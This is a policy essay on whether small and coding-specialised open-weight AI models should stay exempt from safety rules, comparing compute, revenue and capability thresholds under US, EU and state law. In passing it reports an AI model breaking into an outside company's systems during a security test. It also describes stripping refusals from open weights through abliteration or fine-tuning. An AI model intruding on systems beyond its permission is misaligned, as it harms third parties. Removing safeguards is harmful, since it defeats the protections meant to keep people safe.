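# When small and coding-specialised open-weight AI models should stay unrestricted

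## Open weights, small models and coding models: the background

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Some open-weight models run on a laptop, while others need a rack of data-centre hardware and perform nearly as well as the best closed models, whose weights companies keep private. Through 2026 governments and AI companies argued over whether the most capable models, open or closed, should pass safety tests before release. Many supporters of such tests also want smaller or specialised models to stay unrestricted unless credible evidence shows that they are dangerous. Coding models are a difficult case for this position. Programmers use them every day, often on their own machines, but the ability to find software flaws is useful both for fixing them and for breaking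 into systems.

### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Repeating this step produces an answer, an essay or a program. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers used in that calculation, and there are usually billions of them. They start out random, and the developer trains the model by repeatedly adjusting them so that they better predict an enormous quantity of text. The resulting file contains what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of it has the model.

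A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells the answers. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared a closed model to a helper whose company controls all your dealings with it, and an open-weight model to a helper "you just get to take home". A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines and send no data to anyone. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Researchers can inspect the model's calculations and alter parts of them to see what happens. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to the Chinese open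 models would be a "big problem for doing research".

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot see what people do with copies on their own hardware, and it cannot recall those copies. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that US export controls forced the AI company Anthropic to remove public access to its Mythos model in June 2026. Anthropic could comply because the model was closed and its weights were on servers the company controlled. Nobody could have carried out the same order for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

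Safeguards do not last either. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but that behaviour is stored in the weights, so a person who has the weights can train it away. A quicker method, abliteration, finds the part of the model's computation that produces refusals and cancels it. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The danger of an open-weight model therefore depends on what it can do once its refusals are removed.

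In strict use, "open source" requires not only open weights but also freedom of use and the material needed to rebuild the model. Licences for open-weight models vary. Many small coding models come under Apache 2.0, which permits nearly any use, including sale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI attached tighter terms to Kimi K3, its largest model. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a firm that sells access to hosted models and has group revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement first. Such terms restrain legitimate companies but do little to stop a criminal who has a copy of the weights.

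### Size, and why it has two numbers

A model's size is its number of parameters, which determines what hardware it needs. Each parameter takes two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes of memory. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, known as quantisation, reduces this to about 15 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end consumer graphics card. Quantisation usually makes the model slightly less accurate. No law or standard sets an upper limit for "small", but in practice it can mean a model that one person can run on a single high-end card, currently up to roughly 40 billion parameters.

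Many recent models have two relevant parameter counts, total and active. In an older, "dense" design, every parameter helps produce every token. In a mixture-of-experts design, much of the model is split into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. According to *Introducing North Mini Code* (2026), the model that the Canadian company Cohere released in June 2026 has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses 8 at a time, so only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active for any one token. Total parameters determine how much memory a model takes up, while active parameters determine most of the computation per token, and therefore its speed and running cost. The software company JetBrains designed Mellum2 around this trade-off, with 12 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026)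 says it produces 192 tokens a second on a single data-centre card, as fast as an older dense model with 7 billion parameters.

A model with few active parameters can still need too much memory for a home computer. Modal, a cloud-computing company, says that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters per token, but all 80 billion must normally sit in memory. Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the active count as 104 billion.

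| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellum2 | JetBrains | 12 billion | 2.5 billion | 6 GB |
| Devstral Small 2 | Mistral | 24 billion | 24 billion | 12 GB |
| North Mini Code | Cohere | 30 billion | 3 billion | 15 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Alibaba | 32 billion | 32 billion | 16 GB |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Alibaba | 80 billion | 3 billion | 40 GB |
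| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB |

The memory column assumes 4 bits per parameter, except for Kimi K3, where it gives the size of the published files. The first four models are small by the rough limit above. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, from November 2024, is the oldest of the four and has since been used in a fine-tuning experiment and in real malware.

In *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, the AI researcher Raschka tested several open models on his own machines. He found that small mixture-of-experts models, with about 30 billion parameters, could solve challenging programming problems at around 40 tokens a second, which is fast enough for everyday work. He also included a much smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, for reference, and its results showed that the tasks were not trivial.

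### What makes a coding model

A coding-specialised model is one that its developer trained or fine-tuned mainly to write, repair and reason about software. One example is North Mini Code, which Cohere says it fine-tuned in two stages after general training on text. Code made up 70% of the material that counted in the first stage and 61% in the second, and the rest covered reasoning, instruction-following and other subjects. Cohere then used reinforcement learning, in which the model works through a task and receives a reward for success. The tasks were repairs to real software projects and command-line jobs, each inside a sealed container. The model received the full reward if the finished work passed a set of automatic tests, and none otherwise. Across its training pipeline, Cohere used more than 70,000 such checkable tasks from about 5,000 software projects.

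A modern coding model completes code and also works as an agent, reading files, running commands, looking at the errors and trying again. It is still a general language model. JetBrains trained Mellum2 from scratch on ordinary language as well as code, and calls it the "general-purpose" successor to an earlier model that only completed code. The term "coding model" describes where the developer put its effort, and the label alone doesn't limit what the model knows. Any argument for exempting coding models as a class has to take that broader knowledge into account.

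### What "restriction" can mean

People who argue about restricting AI models often have quite different measures in mind. The list below runs roughly from the mildest to the strongest.

1. **Reporting.** A developer must disclose what it has built and what has gone wrong. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposed that large developers publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days.
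2. **Testing before release.** This can be voluntary, as in the executive order on advanced models that President Trump signed in June 2026, or compulsory. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a compulsory version without a veto: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would test the most capable models and recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.
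3. **Licensing.** A developer needs a pass or a permit before it may release the model. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants voluntary reviews to harden into this once the tests have proved themselves.
4. **A ban on release.** A government forbids a particular model or a whole class of them. For open models there is a half-measure, which is to forbid publication of the weights and let the developer sell access from its own servers.
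5. **A ban on use.** The rule falls on the people who run the model. OpenAI would have federal agencies keep frontier systems that nobody has evaluated off government machines, and in July 2026 some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies.

The steps are hard to tell apart in practice. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an equivalent of the US aviation regulator, with power to block a release from its first day. Anthropic's June framework is less definite. It lists several ways to block or deter a dangerous release, from fines to limits on models already in use, and leaves room for policymakers to begin with something lighter. An exemption from reporting only saves a small developer some paperwork, so it is worth less than an exemption from licensing, which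 lets the developer publish without permission.

### The dispute of July 2026

The dispute that brought these measures into the open began with a very large model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI launched it as an online service in July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It scored just behind the leading closed American models on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. US officials were already accusing Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Trump administration considered action, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

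On 24 July a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because released weights are beyond the developer's control and modified versions are hard to trace, but they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Their economic case relied particularly on small models. They argued that organisations should keep the largest systems for the hardest problems and use efficient, specialised ones for everything else. But their request covered all open weights, regardless of a model's size or ability. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 2 August,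 235 companies had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

Anthropic did not sign, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety as cover for its closed-model business. Amodei replied on 27 July, the day the Kimi K3 weights came out, in a statement Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He asked instead for tighter control of chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He disputed the signatories' claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

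The two sides were therefore closer on small models than the heated debate suggested. Neither wanted to restrict harmless ones, but they disagreed over whether someone should have to test the powerful ones first.

### Who proposed to exempt less capable models

Amodei also wrote that "recent industry proposals" had encouraged him. These would test the most capable models, open or closed, from any country, and would entirely exempt less capable ones, "such as those from startups and academia". He did not say whose proposals they were, but the wording suggests he meant Hassabis's. Two weeks earlier, on 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* had suggested an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. It would test "frontier-class" models regardless of origin or openness, while non-frontier models, "say from startups or academia", would be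 exempt.

OpenAI had published a similar idea on 2 June, limiting compulsory evaluation to the most capable systems. By September it was asking Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, as The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei said that many of the rules Anthropic had backed exempted firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to cutting-edge models. The White House followed with its own exemption in August.

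These proposals agree on the principle but use different measures. Hassabis would use a capability threshold, counting a model as frontier-class if it scores high enough on a set of benchmarks that the standards body would keep up to date. Anthropic's June framework starts from a compute threshold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, commonly estimated as six times the active parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 3 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²³ operations. Anthropic's threshold is 10²⁵, more than fifty times higher, and the duties apply only if the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

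The choice of measure matters most for small and coding-specialised open models. Suppose a small company fine-tunes somebody else's open model into a strong hacking tool. Under Anthropic's June criteria, the company is too small to be covered, whatever its tool can do. Hassabis's scheme covers the tool if it scores above the benchmark threshold, but somebody has to run the benchmarks to find out. Anthropic recognised part of this problem, writing that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

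The proposals of 2026 answered two questions about the shared principle only in outline. The first is why smaller and specialised open-weight models should be exempt at all, given that nobody can recall them after a mistake. The second is how to tell whether a given model qualifies.

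## Where existing rules draw the line

Since 2023, lawmakers have used five tests to decide which AI models to leave out of their rules: the model's size, the compute used to train it, the developer's revenue, the model's measured capability, and whether its weights are open. Most rules combine two or three of these. Nearly all of them exempt small coding models or require very little of their developers, usually because of how much compute was used to train the models or how they were released. Hardly any require anyone to check what the model can do.

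### Size and compute: the order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first US rule to single out powerful general models, which it called dual-use foundation models. It defined these as models with broad training data, many uses and "at least tens of billions of parameters" that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks included automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model that met the definition was still covered if its developer added safeguards.

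The order combined size with capability on paper, but in practice the reporting duty depended on compute, which a developer can calculate before training begins. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, any developer that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to tell the government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought a specialised model could be dangerous far below the general threshold, but they set no lower threshold for code.

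President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Under the order, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had published a study of open weights in July 2024. The study compared three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. Restriction could mean a ban on publication, export controls, or a staged release in which more people get access as the developer learns about the risks.

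NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* compares restricting model weights with monitoring them. Restriction might keep weapons knowledge from some people and slow rival states, but it would also hamper safety research and push talent abroad, and it would achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Some commenters on the study argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. Monitoring would let the government target particular risks, but it would require a large public investment and place some burden on small companies. NTIA advised the government to monitor and not to restrict weights for now. It judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and tools already allow.

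The study also described how a rule based on size would have missed a harm that was already happening. People were using open image models well below the threshold, which NTIA took to be 10 billion parameters, to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent.

### Open weights and export controls

The Biden administration's last attempt to control weights exempted open ones. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control mainly on advanced chips. According to its abstract in the Federal Register, the rule also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* lists two exclusions, open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company would therefore have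 needed permission to send the weights of a large closed model to some countries, but not to publish the same weights for anyone to download.

This exclusion is consistent with earlier US export rules, which have long left most published technology outside their scope. An article in Just Security also connects it with the political backlash against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of very large models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Developers of open models feared being held responsible for what other people did with their weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected, among other things, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be equally dangerous.

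The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it, including its controls on weights, in an interim rule released on 16 November 2026 (The Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). The new rule concerns chips and access to data centres, but the department can still act against a single company, as it did with the order that took Anthropic's Mythos offline in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the order required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

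### The European Union: two compute lines and a partial exemption

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the only one of the rules compared here that places duties on the developer of a typical small coding model. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that meets both conditions can still fall outside the definition if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech or playing chess.

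A model that can only complete code might qualify for that exception. Its output is text, but its developer could argue that filling in the next lines of a program is a single task. JetBrains' first Mellum, a code-completion model that preceded Mellum2, had 4 billion parameters and was trained on just over 4 trillion tokens, which works out to almost exactly 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Developers could make this argument for few current coding models, because the rest are still general language models, and calling them coding models does not by itself take them out of the Act.

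The developer of a general-purpose model has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer is exempt from the first two duties, but not the last two, if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use. A developer outside the EU that meets these conditions also does not have to appoint a representative there.

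Under the guidelines, an open-weight model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it and the developer does not charge for it. A research-only licence would fail, as would one that requires users above a certain scale to seek separate permission. Apache 2.0 meets the licence conditions, but the terms of Kimi K3 probably do not, because they require large hosting companies to get a separate agreement.

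The exemption also ends where a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer, whether its model is open or closed, must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, exceeds the threshold if Moonshot AI trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold, based on benchmark results, number of users and other factors. The Commission could use this power on a small model, but the power is better suited to a model that rivals the most advanced general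 models than to one that is good only at breaking into computers.

Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model usually takes on no duties. The guidelines treat the modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and even then the duties cover only the modification. A hobbyist's fine-tuning run uses several orders of magnitude less compute than that, whatever the hobbyist trains the model to do. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August 2026.

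### The states: compute first, then revenue

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same compute threshold as the Biden order, 10²⁶ operations. It defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than that, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a report on the model at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A start-up below that revenue level doesn't have to publish the framework, but the other duties still apply if it trains a frontier model.

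SB 53 has no exception for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which fits publishing weights well. It also requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, so the compute threshold could change.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, mattered more for small models because it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent more than $5 million on the compute. Distillation can put much of a large model's skill into a small one, so counting only the small model's own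 training operations may understate what it can do. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

Illinois's SB 315 also starts in January 2027 and resembles the other two. It adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would impose similar duties nationally. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal risk management and third-party evaluation among its elements.

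### The White House framework: capability, then openness

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), replaced compute with measured capability as the test for which models are covered. It directs several departments to create a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed the threshold and are therefore covered frontier models. Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit for developing, publishing or distributing a model, and it does not mention open weights.

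The exclusion of open weights came two months later, in the framework that was meant to carry out the order. Officials presented the framework to AI companies in a closed meeting on 4 August and did not publish it, so what is known comes from people who spoke to reporters. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three of them as saying that the vetting would not apply to open models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined the last two criteria.

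This gives little guidance to a developer near the boundary, but openness alone appears to exempt a model, however capable it is. The exemption may not last. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that open models are exempt "at least for now", and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that an open model might face review later if it achieved a breakthrough in capability.

Some early reports mentioned only American open models, which left it unclear whether Kimi K3 and its Chinese rivals would be tested. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites people familiar with the meeting, who said officials told the American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to the tests either. Closed foreign models also seem to fall outside the framework, because Xinhua describes it as covering only closed, proprietary American models.

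The accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September did not change this. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments: internal controls during training and deployment, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. They concern frontier models and do not distinguish open from closed ones. Meta and Nvidia both develop open models and signed the accord, so an open frontier model from either would be subject to that company's internal controls and external audit. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Mistral did not sign.

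But the accord binds companies to check themselves and gives the government no new models to test. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) counts such governance questions among those the accord leaves unanswered. The signatories have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

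### Arguments over the exemption

People who otherwise disagree criticised the secrecy. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished the next day. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, told Nolan that it amounted to a licensing regime made in secret. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* that a voluntary scheme for closed models alone puts all the uncertainty on a few companies.

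The exemption was meant to spare open developers some trouble, but even some companies that benefit from it were uneasy. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they didn't know whether they could still choose to submit a model. Their customers might come to prefer closed models that the government had examined, and the companies would then lose business because of the exemption.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made the fullest case against the exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He opposes a ban on open models as a class but thinks publishing a model's weights should not affect whether it faces a safety review. His example is Meta's Muse Spark, whose version 1.1, a closed model, broke into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version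 1.2, and the framework would therefore exempt that version from review.

A review of an open model can still be useful even though anyone can strip out the model's safeguards afterwards. The benchmark in the June order measures what a model can do in cyberattacks, and a model that lacks the skill will still lack it after somebody removes its refusals. MacCarthy instead defends reviews by arguing that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning or distillation. That argument is weak, since the company behind a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer.

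Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the administration in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that a test of a closed model shows what customers will get, because the model stays fixed on its developer's servers, whereas users turn a published model into thousands of variants. A federal test of the original could be out of date within days and still make the model look officially approved. He adds that compulsory testing would favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and would slow American open models to China's benefit. Oktenli would rather test whole systems in use, with their tools, permissions and network access, because he thinks a model becomes dangerous when someone connects it to things it can act on.

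The point about variants is serious. But if cheap fine-tuning can make a harmless model dangerous, it reduces the value of any assurance that the original was safe to exempt, as well as the value of testing the original. Experiments can measure how much fine-tuning adds. Oktenli also concludes that "capability should trigger scrutiny", which is hard to reconcile with a framework that ignores the capability of open models. MacCarthy could make the same statement. Their main disagreement is about whether a government can test and restrict an open model without doing more harm than good.

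MacCarthy believes that a ban on a dangerous open-weight model can work. Most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or use them through large cloud companies, and American law can reach both. A ban would push the model underground, where ordinary businesses would not use it, and an agreement with China could deal with much of the rest. This is plausible for a model like Kimi K3, which needs data-centre hardware, but much less so for a small model. A 16-gigabyte model fits on a memory stick and runs on a home computer, so a mistaken release would be harder to contain, and a ban would mostly affect the people who obeyed it.

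### One coding model under each rule

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct shows what these tests mean for a real small model. The calculation starts from the usual estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

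Alibaba built the model in two stages. According to its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* and *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (both 2024), it trained the general Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens and then continued with another 5.5 trillion, about 70% of them code. With 32 billion parameters and 23.5 trillion tokens in all, the estimate is:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (23.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations

| Rule | What leaves a model out | Status in December 2026 | What it requires for this model |
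|---|---|---|---|
| Biden order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations or fewer (10²³ for biological sequences) | Revoked January 2025 | No report |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Open weights, or fewer than 10²⁶ operations | Rescinded November 2026 | Nothing, on both grounds |
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Under 10²³ operations, or a narrow task; open-source licence removes some duties | In force | Copyright policy and training summary, by August 2027 |
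| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations or fewer, unless the Commission designates the model | In force | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations or fewer; lighter duties under $500 million revenue | In force | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | From January 2027 | Nothing |
| White House framework | Open weights, foreign origin, or cyber ability below the state of the art | Voluntary and unpublished | Nothing |

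Alibaba earns far more than $500 million a year, so this model falls outside the state rules only because of its training compute, which was about one twenty-second of the 10²⁶-operation threshold. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is much closer, at only 2.2 times the estimate. A dense model of the same size would cross it after about 52 trillion training tokens. Alibaba has already trained the later Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion, which took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters would need only about 6.5 × 10²³ operations for the same 36 trillion tokens. Both models can run on the same graphics card, but the mixture-of-experts model could be trained on fifteen times as many tokens and still stay below the EU threshold.

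The second stage of training, which made the model a specialist in code, took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 31% of what Alibaba had used to train the general model. If another company had downloaded the general model and done the same work, it would have stayed just under the one-third limit in the EU's rule on modification. The Commission would not have considered that company the provider of a new model, and the company would not have had to publish a summary of the 5.5 trillion tokens it had added.

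## The case for an exemption and the case against it

The main argument for leaving a model like Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct unrestricted is that it adds little risk when stronger models already exist. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) worked out this idea in detail five months before NTIA relied on it in its July 2024 study.

### The marginal-risk argument

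Applied to small and coding-specialised models, the argument runs as follows:

1. A government should judge a release by the harm it adds, and not by all the harm that people could do with the model.
2. A model that is no more capable than what is already public adds little harm, because a criminal could use the existing tools instead.
3. Most small and coding-specialised models are no more capable than what is already public.
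4. Restricting a model takes real benefits away from the people who would use it lawfully.
5. Governments should therefore leave these models unrestricted unless there is credible evidence that a particular one adds serious harm.

Kapoor and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They write that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not account for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Also, only tests can support the claim that most small models are no more capable than public ones.

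Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for checking whether open models make some kind of misuse worse. An analyst names the threat and the people who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk that open models add, estimates how easily new defences could absorb it, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but does not by itself show an increase in risk.

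They judged the marginal risk low for the automatic discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it crashes. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the tuned model with others who had no technical skill, and many of these models ran on a phone or a laptop. As NTIA noted, a rule based on size would have missed these small image models.

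The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that governments should judge openness by marginal risk, the harm a release would add. OpenAI applied this principle to gpt-oss, its open-weight release of August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company gave marginal risk more weight than before because it could do little once the weights were out, and it compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says the extra risk of open models over closed ones remains unclear.

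The comparison with "what is already public" also has to include cost and convenience. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people own the hardware to run it, and a company that hosts it can watch for abuse. A weaker model that runs unobserved on a home computer might still give a criminal help that is hard to get from Kimi K3.

### What a restriction would cost

Kapoor and colleagues list several benefits of open weights, including easier customisation, more competition and closer outside scrutiny. Researchers also need models that stay available, since nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model that its developer has retired. But some research also needs the training data, which most open-weight developers do not publish. The July 2026 industry letter argued that open weights help start-ups, universities and small laboratories most, CyberScoop reported. The US Commerce Department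 gave a similar reason for leaving open weights out of its 2025 export rule, saying that the social and economic benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*).

The same small organisations would find compliance hardest. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that a rich laboratory can handle compulsory testing more easily than a small open-source team can. It calls an exemption for smaller developers "the right structure", but says AI laboratories shouldn't set the thresholds alone. The number of models would also make it hard to examine them all. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. At one hour per model, one examiner would need about 75 working years.

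Enforcement would be hard too. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint because they are scarce and traceable, but a small model needs few of them. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of training Meta's whole Llama 2 series at about $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices, which many organisations in many countries could pay. Chinese models already made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute, so many users could switch to them if American developers stopped publishing. These difficulties are a strong argument against a ban on use, but a weaker one against testing before release, because companies such as Cohere, Mistral and Alibaba are easy to find and want legitimate customers.

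In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law may restrict weights because of the dangerous things they make possible. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are pure speech. If so, courts would apply strict scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve a compelling interest and reach no further than necessary. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and would build speech protections into any licensing regime regardless. American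 courts generally expect a government that licenses speech to decide quickly, allow judicial review and bear the burden of proof. Exempting harmless models would make such a regime easier to defend because the regime would delay fewer harmless publications.

### Small models in safety research

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that governments require any laboratory releasing a frontier model to publish a small open "analog" of it within one to three months. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data and distil it from the large model, with between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters. Outside researchers could then use the analog to look for dangerous behaviour and develop remedies, which the laboratory could apply to the original.

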